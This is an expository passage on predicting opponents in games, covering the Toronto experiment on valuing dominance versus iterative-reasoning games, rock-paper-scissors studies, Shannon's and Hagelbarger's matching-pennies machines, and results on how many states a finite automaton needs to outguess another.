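In the dominance game, column A pays the opponent more than B or C in every row. A participant who is certain that the opponent is rational can therefore expect A, reply with c and collect $12. The participant doesn't need to simulate the opponent's reasoning, because rational players in general don't choose a column that pays them less than another column in every row.

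The iterative-reasoning game has no such column, so the participant has to follow the opponent's reasoning. The lowest type in this version of the model considers only its own payoffs. An opponent of this type would choose C, which has both the highest average payoff and the highest single payoff. A participant of this type would choose a, which has the highest average, or b, which has the highest single payoff. The opponent's best response to a is B, and to b is C. However many steps the reasoning continues, the opponent plays B or C and the participant plays a or b.

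Row a pays $12 or $13 against B or C. A participant who is sure the opponent will choose B can get $14 by choosing row b. Anyone who can model a rational opponent should therefore expect more than $12 from the iterative-reasoning game and prefer it to the dominance game. This preference holds for any attitude to risk consistent with expected utility theory. Standard game theory gives the same ranking, because the iterative-reasoning game is worth about $12.13 to the participant at the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

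The ranking is different for someone who knows only that the opponent is rational. Column A is the best response to c, c to D, D to d, and d to A. An opponent who expected c would therefore be rational to choose A, so the participant can't rule out any column just by assuming that the opponent is rational. Halevy and colleagues call this weaker standard 2-rationalizability, which requires only that players are rational and believe that the others are too.

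Row a is the safe action because it pays at least $11 against every column except A, where it pays nothing. If all four columns seem equally likely, row a is worth $9 on average, which is more than any other row but less than the $12 from the dominance game. If the participant expects C but sees a one-in-thirteen chance of A, row a is worth exactly $12 on average, so a slightly larger chance of A can reverse the preference.

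The safe action is also why Halevy and colleagues couldn't rely on moves alone. Someone who had worked through the opponent's reasoning would usually choose row a, and so would someone who couldn't predict the opponent but saw that row a had the best average payoff. They would make the same move but put different values on the game.

The experiment took place online in April 2020 with 235 students at the University of Toronto. Each chose a row against two kinds of opponent, an undergraduate from any discipline and a doctoral student in economics who had taken relevant advanced courses. The opponents had already moved in earlier sessions, so participants did not need to worry about affecting anyone else's earnings. Participants had to spend at least three minutes on each game before choosing, and they could write notes to themselves about their reasons. They then said, for each sure amount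 from $8 to $14 in 25-cent steps, whether they would take it or play the game with the row they had chosen.

Each student faced two opponents, which gave 470 pairs of choices. Most choices in each game were sensible. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) report in a supplement to the paper that students chose the safe action in 298 of the 470 cases (63 percent) and, in the dominance game, row c in 352 (75 percent).

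Participants' valuations fit the theory much less well. They preferred the iterative-reasoning game in only 212 of 470 cases (45 percent). In the other 258, they valued the dominance game at least as highly, which someone who can model a rational opponent should not do.

Some of them may just have liked smaller games. To check this, the experimenters included two other three-by-three games with the same payoffs for the participant but no dominant column for the opponent. Excluding everyone who valued all the small games equally still left 134 of 263 cases (51 percent) in which the dominance game did at least as well. Participants suspecting that opponents choose at random doesn't explain the result either, because against a random opponent, row c in the dominance game is worth $6.67, while row a in the iterative-reasoning game is worth $9.

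A larger worry is that careless answers would also produce a share of about half. There is some evidence that carelessness doesn't explain the result. Two-thirds of the participants ranked the games the same way against both opponents, whereas unrelated answers would have agreed only about half the time. Participants' preferences were also related to their notes. Among those who seemed sure that their opponent was rational, 42 percent of people whose notes described the opponent's move in the iterative-reasoning game as predictable preferred that game, compared with 26 percent of people whose notes didn't.

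The paper's most striking figure, 63 percent, needs some caution. Halevy and colleagues picked out the 197 cases in which participants chose row c in the dominance game and valued the game at $12 or $12.25, which suggests they were certain of a rational opponent. In 125 of these cases, or 63 percent, participants did not prefer the iterative-reasoning game. But selecting the people who gave the dominance game the highest reasonable valuation would raise this percentage even if certainty about the opponent made no difference. The list of sure amounts was also coarse. Of all 343 cases in which participants chose row c and gave a possible valuation, 189 did not show the predicted preference, but 29 of those were ties at $12.25 that could hide a small preference for the iterative-reasoning game. Without those ties, the count is 160 of 343, or 47 percent.

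The doctoral opponents did not have the effect that the experimenters expected. If people find cleverer opponents harder to model, they should turn to the dominance game when they face a doctoral student. The whole sample shows a slight tendency the other way:

| | Prefers the iterative-reasoning game against an undergraduate | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefers it against a doctoral student** | 67 | 49 |
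| **Does not** | 29 | 90 |

Of the 235 participants, 116 preferred the iterative-reasoning game against a doctoral student, and 96 preferred it against an undergraduate. Halevy and colleagues write that they were surprised by the direction of this difference. Perhaps participants expected economists to play as textbooks prescribe and so found them easier to predict. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that many people can't predict a rational opponent in a game like this one, but it doesn't show that they think that opponent is cleverer than they are.

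Alaoui and Penta's account of playing against a superior fits some of these results. A participant who thought one step ahead and predicted that the opponent would choose C would play row a, and might still play it against an opponent who could be thinking further ahead. But a participant who fully trusted that prediction would value the game at $13. The lower valuations suggest that many people chose a good move without much confidence in any model of the opponent.

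### Small stakes and single games

The same choices often fit several explanations, so researchers also test models by how well they predict the choices of many people across many games. Any such model needs some account of level 0, and a poor one can make the model predict badly even if its account of the higher levels is good. A system called GameNet used a neural network for level 0 and added steps of reasoning on top. But a network flexible enough to learn level-0 behaviour from data might also learn to imitate strategic reasoning, and the added steps would then be weak evidence of how people reason.

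In *ElementaryNet*, Greg d'Eon and colleagues (2025) proved that GameNet's network had this problem and replaced it with one that provably can't express strategic behaviour, so any strategic pattern has to come from the steps of reasoning. The new system predicted human choices in one-shot games about as well as GameNet did, and its fitted parameters pointed to iterated reasoning. This is good evidence that modelling nested reasoning helps predict what a population does. It is compatible with Halevy and colleagues' result, because a model can correctly predict the most common moves even if many of the people who make them have no clear idea of what their opponents will do.

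The stakes in these experiments were small. The average participant in Toronto earned about 18 Canadian dollars, including 5 for turning up, and students in Friedenberg and Kneeland's experiment earned about £15 plus small fees. Since Alaoui and Penta found that people reason further ahead when the reward is larger, these experiments probably underestimate how far ahead people reason when the stakes are high.

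Most of the games were also new to the players, who got no feedback between choices. With feedback, people can start to look like deep reasoners without reasoning more deeply. Guesses in Nagel's game fell from round to round, but most players stayed within about two steps of the previous average. If the first average is 36.7 and everyone then guesses two-thirds of the previous average, the guesses in the next three rounds are 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. A newcomer would need about four steps of reasoning to reach 10.9 in a single round, while these players take only one step each round.

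## People against machines in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

Two players who meet only once have to predict each other by reasoning about how the other thinks, but if they meet hundreds of times, they can also extrapolate from each other's past moves. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies are useful for studying this skill because the rules are simple and a player can beat chance in the long run only by predicting the opponent.

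In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, playing each move with probability one third. A player who does this wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Someone who wins many more than that over a long game has almost certainly found a pattern in the opponent's moves.

### Finding the rule behind a fixed opponent

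In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), the psychologists Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul tested which patterns people can find in an opponent's moves. Brockbank's *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023) describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0, and a loss −1. Each program followed a fixed rule in 90 percent of rounds and made one of the other two moves in the rest, so a student who knew the rule could win 90 percent of the time.

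| What the program's move depends on | The program's rule | Students' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier move | Four programs with different rules, such as copying the student's last move | 59.1% to 66.5% |
| The last result | Repeat after a win; after a loss, play what beats its last move; after a tie, play what its last move beats | 41.3% |
| The last result | Repeat after a tie; after a win, play what beats its last move; after a loss, play what its last move beats | 39.7% |
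| The last result and its own last change of move | A separate response to each of nine combinations | 34.1% |

The students quickly learned to beat the first four programs, which call for only a simple reply. Against the copying program, a student who has just played rock should expect rock and play paper, then expect paper and play scissors. Anyone who keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors will win most rounds, even without realising that the opponent is copying. Some students may therefore have had high win rates without understanding the rule a program followed.

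The fifth program takes more work to beat because the student needs a different response after a win, a tie and a loss. If the student has just beaten its rock with paper, it will probably play paper, so the student should switch from paper to scissors. If both have just played rock, it will probably play scissors, so the student should stay with rock. If its paper has just beaten the student's rock, it will probably repeat paper, so the student should switch from rock to scissors. In the last 100 rounds, students did better than chance against the fifth and sixth programs only after ties. They never did reliably better than chance against the seventh.

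A student could have missed a pattern because they never thought of it, couldn't confirm it, or couldn't work out how to respond. To separate these explanations, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues built a program around the language model GPT-4o (*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, 2025). The program writes guesses in plain English about the opponent's rule, uses them to predict the next move, and scores each guess by how often its predictions are right. Against the same seven opponents, it mostly succeeded and failed against the same ones as the students. The exception was the copying opponent, which students beat easily but the program often misread.

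When the researchers gave the program a correct description of each rule, it won more than 80 percent of rounds against six of the seven opponents. Generating more guesses of the same kind didn't help, so the program's main difficulty was generating the right rule. People may fail for the same reason, but the similar win rates of people and the program are only weak evidence for this, because very different ways of thinking can produce them.

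### Programs that adapt to the player

In Brockbank and Vul's second experiment, eight programs tried to predict the students' moves. Each program counted how often the student had made each possible response to certain earlier events, predicted the most common response, and played the move that beats it. The simplest programs kept three counts, while the most complex kept 27, three for each of nine combinations of earlier events.

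The students lost reliably to the three programs with 27 counts. When the program used the student's last two moves, 16 of 20 students lost more rounds than they won. But 17 of 21 students beat one of the two programs with only three counts, and 22 of 26 beat the other. Brockbank concluded that people can change simple habits when an opponent exploits them, but can't get rid of more complex ones.

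One of the two simplest programs tracked how the student's move related to the program's own last move. To see how students might have beaten it, Brockbank simulated players who followed a fixed rule, such as always cycling through rock, paper and scissors. About 36 percent of these players won 40 to 80 more of the 300 rounds than they lost, but roughly a tenth lost every round.

A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors can lose every round. Suppose the program happens to win the first two rounds, playing paper against the player's rock and then scissors against the player's paper. The player's second move matched the program's first, so the program predicts that the player will match its last move again by playing scissors. It plays rock and wins, because scissors is also next in the player's cycle. Each later move in the cycle also matches the program's previous move, so the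 program keeps winning. Since most students beat this program, they probably kept to a cycle only while it was working.

### Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines

In the 1950s, long before these experiments, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine that played matching pennies by exploiting people's habits. The machines used relays, which are electrically operated switches. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how both worked and recreates them in software.

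Shannon's machine plays the matcher. Before each round, it looks up whether its opponent won the round before last, whether they then kept or changed their choice, and whether they won the last round. This gives eight situations. For each one, the machine stores whether the opponent kept or changed their choice the last two times it arose. If they did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise, it chooses at random.

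In the example below, a person plays the same side of the coin after winning and switches sides after losing. The machine starts with an empty memory.

| Round | Situation | Earlier responses in this situation | Machine | Person | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | None | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 2 | None yet | None | Heads (random) | Tails | Person |
| 3 | Lost, changed, won | None | Tails (random) | Tails | Machine |
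| 4 | Won, kept, lost | None | Tails (random) | Heads | Person |
| 5 | Lost, changed, won | Kept | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 6 | Won, kept, lost | Changed | Heads (random) | Tails | Person |
| 7 | Lost, changed, won | Kept, kept | Tails (predicted) | Tails | Machine |
| 8 | Won, kept, lost | Changed, changed | Heads (predicted) | Heads | Machine |

By round 7, the machine has recorded the person keeping the same side of the coin twice in the same situation, so it predicts tails and wins. In round 8, it predicts a change and wins again. If the person never varies the habit, the machine will eventually predict every move.

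Real people have weaker habits of this kind. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), people played against a computer that played at random, and they were more likely to change their move after a loss or a draw. This habit couldn't hurt their results against a random opponent, but a machine like Shannon's could exploit it.

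Someone who knew how Shannon's machine worked could beat it the way Scriven's avoider does, by copying its calculation and doing the opposite. When the two stored responses for the current situation agree, the person knows the machine's prediction and can defy it. The stored responses then differ, so the machine chooses at random the next time that situation comes up, and the person wins half the time. If the person repeats the most recent response in that random round, the stored responses agree again. Predicted and random rounds therefore alternate in each situation, and the person wins three-quarters of the rounds on average. However, it is difficult to keep track of up to 16 stored responses during play.

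Hagelbarger's machine is harder to predict. It also distinguishes eight situations, but defines them by its own wins and moves. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 records whether keeping or changing its coin would have won more often. The machine always follows the counter if it won the last two rounds in that situation. If it won only one of them, it follows the counter three times out of four on average, and if it lost both, it chooses at random. An opponent who finds its pattern will therefore soon face random play.

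The two machines also played each other. Shannon's used about half as many relays but won by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. In the software version, it won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over 100 rounds and was ahead in all ten matches after 200 rounds. Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program that searches the whole game for the longest earlier sequence matching the most recent moves. It beat both older designs by about 113 to 87 over 200 rounds.

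Breazu and colleagues report that all three designs usually beat people, but they published no scores for their own program in these games because the outcomes varied so much from person to person.

In a 1953 memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to the mathematician John von Neumann's, which is to choose at random. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins a guessing game by copying his opponent's facial expression and noticing what thoughts it gives him. Shannon's machine also tries to predict its opponent, but it only extrapolates from past moves instead of simulating the opponent as the boy does.

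### Beating a known habit

A player who knows an opponent's habit may not need to know which moves beat which. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) consider repeated games in which each move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won a round. The opponent knows the rules and follows a fixed, biased strategy.

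One such opponent always plays a best response to the player's last move, so the player can learn from its responses which move beats which. In rock-paper-scissors, the player tries rock, paper and scissors in the first three rounds, and the opponent responds with paper, scissors and rock in rounds two to four. If the player also plays rock in round four, the opponent will play paper in round five, so the player chooses scissors and wins. The player can win every later round in the same way. In a game with *n* moves, the winning streak starts in round *n* + 2.

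Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random outcome becomes more likely when it hasn't come up for a while. This opponent prepares for whichever move the player has used least. The player first uses the opponent's responses to learn the necessary moves, then makes one move, such as scissors, the rarest and never plays it again. The opponent keeps expecting scissors and playing rock, so from round 3*n* the player can win every round by playing paper.

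Learning the right response to a move matters as much as predicting the move. Blum and Dutz describe a six-move game in which a player who has the rules slightly wrong correctly predicts every move the opponent makes, yet loses two out of every three rounds and ties the rest. Blum and Dutz's opponents are easier to exploit than people because they never deviate from their strategies.

Blum and Dutz also describe an earlier method, by Feldman and colleagues, that needs no knowledge of the opponent's habits. The player copies the opponent so that each pairing of moves occurs about as often with the roles reversed. For example, if the opponent has often played paper against the player's rock, the player tries to play paper against the opponent's rock about as often. In a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the wins and losses from these rounds roughly cancel out, so the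 player can break even in the long run without knowing which moves win.

### Trying to play at random

Many players of matching pennies know they should choose at random, but people who try to produce random sequences usually switch too often, because long runs of the same outcome don't look random to them. Someone who switches between heads and tails 60 percent of the time may still show heads half the time, but a matcher who always expects a switch wins 60 percent of rounds against them.

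In *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games* (1992), the psychologists Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu studied whether competition makes people better at producing random sequences. Brockbank summarises this line of work as showing that playing against someone may make people less predictable, but the same biases remain. Competition gives players a reason to hide their patterns, but they still have to choose each move themselves, and the moves they remember may influence them.

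Professional athletes have more practice and much more to gain. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that leading tennis players changed direction too often for their serves to be random. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found no such pattern in professional footballers' penalty kicks. This may be because a player's penalty kicks are usually far apart, which gives him less chance to balance one kick against the last.

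Researchers disagree about whether athletes can use this skill in unfamiliar games. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers in a laboratory played close to equilibrium, both in a game modelled on penalty kicks and in a card game that was new to them. Students did much worse. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested students, professional bridge players, leading poker players and professional footballers from the United States. None of the groups generally played close to equilibrium, and they concluded that professionals probably couldn't transfer their skill to the laboratory.

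Wooders then re-examined the footballers' choices in the card game. Players who had used a card too often in the first half tended to use it too rarely in the second. Their totals were therefore close to the equilibrium frequencies even though their play wasn't random. The students did better by several measures. An opponent who noticed the footballers' correction could have exploited it, so the case for transfer is much weaker.

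### When the right odds are not equal

Choosing at random is not enough if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies wins 3 pennies when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 1 when they differ. The matcher should show heads only a third of the time, even though matching on heads wins more. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, the opponent loses 4*p* − 1 pennies on average by showing heads and 1 − 2*p* by showing tails. These losses are equal when *p* is one third, and the matcher then wins a third of a penny per round on average, whatever the opponent does. A matcher who tosses a fair coin wins nothing on average against an opponent who always shows tails.

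People find it hard to follow an equilibrium strategy. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-paper-scissors play*, changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium no longer gave each move the same probability. Their participants' play was still closer to choosing each move equally often than to the equilibrium.

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, studied how people differ in such games. They paired 64 people in a game with two actions, where each player should have chosen one action a third of the time and the other two-thirds. The larger prize came with the two-thirds action for one player in each pair and with the one-third action for the other. Players in the second role chose the action with the larger prize 48 percent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45 percent in the next 100, instead of 33 percent. Only 15 percent of them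 won more points than their opponents.

The researchers compared each person's choices with three ways of learning. The simplest is to repeat actions that have worked well. The second is to predict the opponent's next move from how often they have chosen each action. The most sophisticated is to also consider how one's own moves may change what the opponent does next. This last model fitted most participants best, while the simplest was the best fit for fewer than 10 percent. Among players in the harder role, those who seemed more sophisticated played closer to equilibrium and fell less far behind their opponents, but they didn't earn significantly more points in total.

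This doesn't prove that better learning caused the better play, because the researchers inferred both from the same choices. Sophistication also correlated with higher scores on some reasoning tests, but only among players in the easier role and only in the first 100 rounds. Griessinger and colleagues found no clear relation between sophistication and how well people reasoned in games they played only once. The number of reasoning steps someone takes in a one-shot game may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they learn an opponent's habits.

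A further experiment replaced the human opponents with computers. Players in the easier role won more points against a computer that only extrapolated than against one that considered its own influence on them. The type of computer made no significant difference for players in the harder role.

### Letting a coin or a watch decide

A player who can't choose at random unaided can use an object such as a coin. In ordinary matching pennies, one toss per move is enough. In rock-paper-scissors, the player can make the three moves equally likely by tossing the coin twice and playing rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads. After two tails, the player tosses twice more. This takes an average of two and two-thirds tosses per move.

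A watch is quicker but needs more care. A player might look at the second hand and play rock from 0 to 19 seconds, paper from 20 to 39, and scissors from 40 to 59. But the students in Brockbank and Vul's first experiment took about 2.3 seconds per round, so they would have made the same move about nine times in a row. Dividing the seconds by three and using the remainder works better, because a delay of one second then changes the move. Even this can fail if the player looks at regular intervals or the opponent can see the watch.

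The same method works in the game with unequal prizes. The player shows heads when the number of seconds on the watch is divisible by three, which happens a third of the time, and tails otherwise. Working out that probability takes some algebra, but someone else can do it in advance and write the rule on a card. A player who couldn't derive the strategy or produce a random sequence unaided could still mimic it with the card and the watch.

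A player who chooses at random gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. In Brockbank and Vul's first experiment, random choices would have earned an average of 200 points over 300 rounds against any of the seven programs. A student who knew the program's rule could have averaged 795.

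## How large a machine must be to outguess another

A finite automaton changes state by a fixed rule, so it can't make itself unpredictable by tossing a coin before every move. When two automata with *n* and *m* states play each other, they must return to an earlier pair of states within *nm* rounds, and from then on the play repeats. A large enough opponent can therefore predict any automaton of a given size, and game theorists have worked out roughly how large it has to be.

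### Two machines and endless matching pennies

Two players each submit an automaton, and the machines play matching pennies forever. A player's score is the average amount won per round in the long run. The matcher's machine may have up to *m* states and the opponent's up to *n*. Both players may choose their machines at random, for example by tossing coins to fill in the table of moves, but the machines themselves follow their tables exactly.

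The opponent has to choose its machine at random, because a matcher who knew the machine could beat it with one of the same size. The matcher's machine would copy the opponent's states and show the same side of the coin in each. The opponent would then lose every round, so the matcher's machine would only need to copy the changes of state that follow the opponent's losses.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states the matcher needs when it knows only that its opponent has at most *n* states. He assumed that the players can consider every machine within their limits, however long that takes.

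He proved two theorems. The first shows that a single fixed machine with *n*² × 2^*n* × *n*^(2*n*) states can win all but finitely many rounds against every *n*-state opponent. The second concerns a matcher limited to *m* states, where *m* is at least *n* but grows so slowly that (ln *m*)/*n* tends to 0 as *n* grows. The matcher's average winnings then also tend to 0, which is what it would win against a coin-tosser. Every polynomial in *n* grows this slowly, so even with *n*^100 states, the matcher's advantage disappears as *n* grows.

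*n* may have to be very large before the limiting result applies. When *n* is 1,000, for example, a machine with *n*^100 states has almost 2^997 states, close to the number at which prediction starts to work very well.

### Why extra states gain so little

The proof of the second theorem uses a simple defence for the smaller player. The player tosses a coin *n* times and builds a machine that shows those results in order, repeatedly, whatever the other machine does.

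Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the matcher's machine has a million states. The machine's state at the start of each pass through the sequence determines how it will respond to everything in the next 1,000 rounds, so it has at most a million ways of playing a pass. Each way is a series of guesses about fair coin tosses, and the chance that at least 600 of the 1,000 guesses are right is less than one in 400 million. The chance that any of the million ways does so well is therefore less than one in 400. If none does, the matcher's machine wins fewer than 60 percent of the rounds in every pass.

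In general, the chance that any one way of playing wins clearly more than half the rounds shrinks exponentially with *n*. When *n* is large, a polynomial number of ways is therefore unlikely to include one that wins that often, but an exponential number can.

People are bad at producing random sequences, but someone could use this defence by tossing a coin 1,000 times, writing down the results and playing them repeatedly in order. An opponent with a notebook could record the first pass and win every round after it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a machine needs a separate state for everything it might have to remember. A notebook with room for 1,000 tosses can be in 2^1,000 different states, although the tosses take up only as much computer memory as 125 characters of text. A machine can therefore have exponentially more states than its opponent with only modestly more memory.

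The player with the fixed sequence does not need to choose it at random if that player has sufficiently more states than the matcher. In the 1997 survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman showed that when *m* log *m* is very small compared with *n*, there is a single sequence of length *n* that every *m*-state matcher can match in only about half the rounds. The number of possible matchers is then small enough that one sequence can be irregular enough for all of them.

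### Counting the machines to tell apart

Ben-Porath's winning machine works by elimination. It starts by playing the moves that would beat the first machine on a list of all *n*-state automata. When it loses a round, it moves on to the next machine on the list that fits the play so far. The list has *n*^(2*n*+1) × 2^*n* machines, or about 10^24 when *n* is 10, and the winning machine needs up to *n* states for each.

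Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, pointed out that the matcher doesn't need to identify the whole machine. To win every round, it needs to know only the pattern of moves the opponent makes while losing. At most *n* × 2^(*n*+1) such patterns use exactly *n* states. For ten states, that is about 20,000 patterns instead of 10^24 machines.

The matcher needs at least about 2^*n* states. Some opponents repeat a pattern of *n* moves for as long as they lose, and to beat one of them, the matcher's machine must eventually enter a loop of states that plays the same pattern. Loops for different patterns can't share a state, because once the machine keeps winning, its current state determines all its later moves. For *n* = 10, there are 99 patterns that aren't repeats of a shorter one, if patterns that differ only in their starting point count as the same. Each needs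 ten states, for a total of 990. Opponents with ten states can also repeat shorter patterns, and adding loops for those raises the minimum to 1,966.

Makarov also proved that 2^*n* states multiplied by some polynomial are enough. His machine tries the possible patterns in a random order and moves to the next whenever it loses. The opponent may be in the wrong state when its pattern comes up, so the machine contains many copies of each pattern. Makarov showed that at least one order beats every *n*-state opponent, but he didn't identify it. The polynomial is large, and for *n* = 10 his construction could need hundreds of millions of states.

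Makarov presents this as an improvement on Ben-Porath, but Neyman had already reached a size of 2^*n* times a polynomial in 1997. Neyman's matcher also guesses patterns at random and beats any given opponent with probability close to 1, whereas Makarov's is a single fixed machine that beats every opponent. The difference is small, because a polynomially larger version of Neyman's machine would fail so rarely that at least one of the random choices would have to beat every opponent.

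### A gradual threshold

A matcher with 2.001^*n* states was already known to win nearly every round in the limit. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) proved that one with 1.999^*n* states does almost as well, so its winnings do not collapse just below the 2^*n* threshold.

A matcher can manage with fewer states because its stored patterns don't have to be perfect. A pattern that is right 99 times in 100 wins nearly as much as a perfect one, and it works against many similar opponents. The trade-off depends on how much information the matcher can hold. To be wrong in only a share *e* of the rounds, it needs at least 1 − *H*(*e*) bits for each of the opponent's *n* random tosses, where

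*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

A machine with 2^(*n*/2) states can store half a bit per toss. Setting 1 − *H*(*e*) to one half gives *e* ≈ 0.11, so this matcher can't win more than about 89 percent of rounds in the limit.

| Matcher's number of states | Result against *n*-state opponents as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Any polynomial in *n* | Wins half the rounds |
| 2^(*n*/2) | Wins at most about 89 percent |
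| 1.999^*n* | Wins nearly all, but a small share of losses remains |
| 2.001^*n* | The share of losses shrinks to zero |
| 2^*n* times a large enough polynomial | One definite machine loses only finitely many rounds |

In other games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the number 2 in the threshold becomes the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. If the larger machine's number of states reaches this threshold, it does as well as if it saw each move in advance, whatever the payoffs. Particular payoffs may require fewer states, and Neyman and Spencer left open how many fewer. Nobody had yet determined exactly how well the best matcher does between the polynomial sizes and 2^*n*.

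Prediction also takes time. A matcher with unlimited memory could list all the ten-state machines that fit the play so far and choose the move that most of them would make. Each loss would eliminate at least half the list, so the matcher could lose at most 79 rounds before only the right machine was left. For *n* states, this bound grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Neyman and Spencer cite a proof that an unlimited player can win almost every round if the number of rounds grows faster than *n* log *n*, and a conjecture that the player's advantage is worth nothing in a much shorter game.

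### Too few states to count to a hundred

Limits on memory can also help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, two players with unlimited memory always defect at equilibrium. Cooperating in the last round earns nothing later, so both defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round.

Suppose instead that both players must use machines with fewer than 100 states, and that each submits one that cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs used earlier, they earn 300 points each. A player could get 302 by defecting only in round 100, but that takes 100 states, because the opponent cooperates in every earlier round and the machine needs a new state to count each one. Defecting from round 99 onwards still gives only 294 + 5 + 1 = 300, and defecting earlier gives less. Cooperation is therefore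 an equilibrium. Neyman proved in 1985 that limits on the machines can sustain cooperation even when the limits are very large.

### Replies that are easy to run and hard to find

The theorems about size assume that each player can find the best machine within the size limit. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, asked how hard that search is when a player already knows the opponents' machines. With a fixed number of players, it can be done in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The search is difficult if the number of players can grow.

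Against tit for tat, for example, a player has three simple loops to compare. Cooperating forever averages 3 points a round, defecting forever averages 1, and alternating between the two averages 2.5. A player facing a single opponent with *n* states has only *n* situations to consider, but nine opponents with ten states each can be in a billion combinations.

Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that even with one opponent, finding a best response is no longer a polynomial problem when the player knows only the probabilities of the machines the opponent might be using. The problem becomes polynomial again if the number of possible machines has a limit known in advance.

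Fortnow and Whang give an example from the prisoner's dilemma, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, in which the best reply is simple but takes very long to discover through play. The opponent's machine defects until the other player has made a particular sequence of moves, the password. It then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. If the password has 20 moves, the machine needs 21 states. The best reply also needs 21 states, and it plays the password and then defects forever, earning 5 points a round from then on. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and no matter what order a player tries them in, at least one will still be untried after 1,048,576 rounds.

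Matching pennies has no such passwords, because a player who can predict the next move wins the same amount whether that move is heads or tails. Fortnow and Whang describe a fast program that learns to beat any automaton at matching pennies within a polynomial number of rounds. The program repeats a test sequence, uses the responses to work out the opponent's state, and records which moves win from that state. The program's memory can grow during play, so this result doesn't conflict with Ben-Porath's theorem.

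### A strategy that no program can answer best

For any given automaton, some automaton is a best response, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A computer program with unlimited time and memory can find it, but Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that the difficulty remains when the players themselves are programs. In many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some programs have a best response that no program can carry out. Their result applies when later payoffs count for less. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already proved the same for long-run average payoffs.

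Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use a construction that is fairly easy to follow. Start by numbering all possible programs. Each takes a number as its input and either prints something and stops or runs forever. The opponent treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In round 2^*t*, the player's move counts as an answer to a question about program *t* when its input is its own number, *t*:

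| What program *t* does with input *t* | Right answer in round 2^*t* |
|---|---|
| Prints 0 and stops | Cooperate |
| Prints anything else and stops | Defect |
| Runs forever | Either move |

The opponent then plays as follows:

1. It cooperates to begin with, including in the test rounds.
2. In every round, it runs the programs from past tests for a limited number of steps, and it raises the limit each time.
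3. When one of these programs stops, it looks up the answer the player gave.
4. If the answer was wrong, it defects forever. Otherwise, it carries on cooperating.

The opponent can set a test without having the right answer. It does a finite amount of work in each round, so its strategy is computable.

The player's best response is to give the right answer in every test and defect in all other rounds. The first 1,024 rounds contain only ten tests, and tests get rarer after that, so the player's average payoff approaches 5, the highest possible. This strategy exists because there is a fact about which answers are right for every test.

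No program can carry out this strategy. Suppose a program R passed every test. Someone could then write another program that takes a number *t*, simulates R's game against the opponent up to round 2^*t*, and prints 1 if R cooperates in that round or 0 if R defects. This new program has its own number, say *k*. If R cooperates in round 2^*k*, program *k* prints 1 when given *k* as input, so R should have defected. If R defects, the program prints 0, so R should have cooperated. Either way R fails the test, just as the predictor fails against Scriven's avoider. The opponent eventually detects the failure and defects forever, and R averages at most 1.

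This opponent punishes a single mistake forever, but Fortnow and Whang built one that returns to cooperating after each punishment and also computes its moves quickly. It punishes every program repeatedly, for long enough to keep the program's long-run average payoff at or below 2.5. A player who knew all the answers would average 4, which is also what a lone defector gets in their version of the game.

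These results depend on the game never ending. For any finite number of rounds, a program can contain a short list of all the answers it needs, though no single program can produce a correct list for every length. For example, a player given ten correct answers could play the first 1,024 rounds perfectly without being able to work out any of those answers. When later payoffs count for less, a long enough list also brings a player arbitrarily close to the best response, because mistakes made after the list runs out barely reduce the total payoff.

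### Which games allow it

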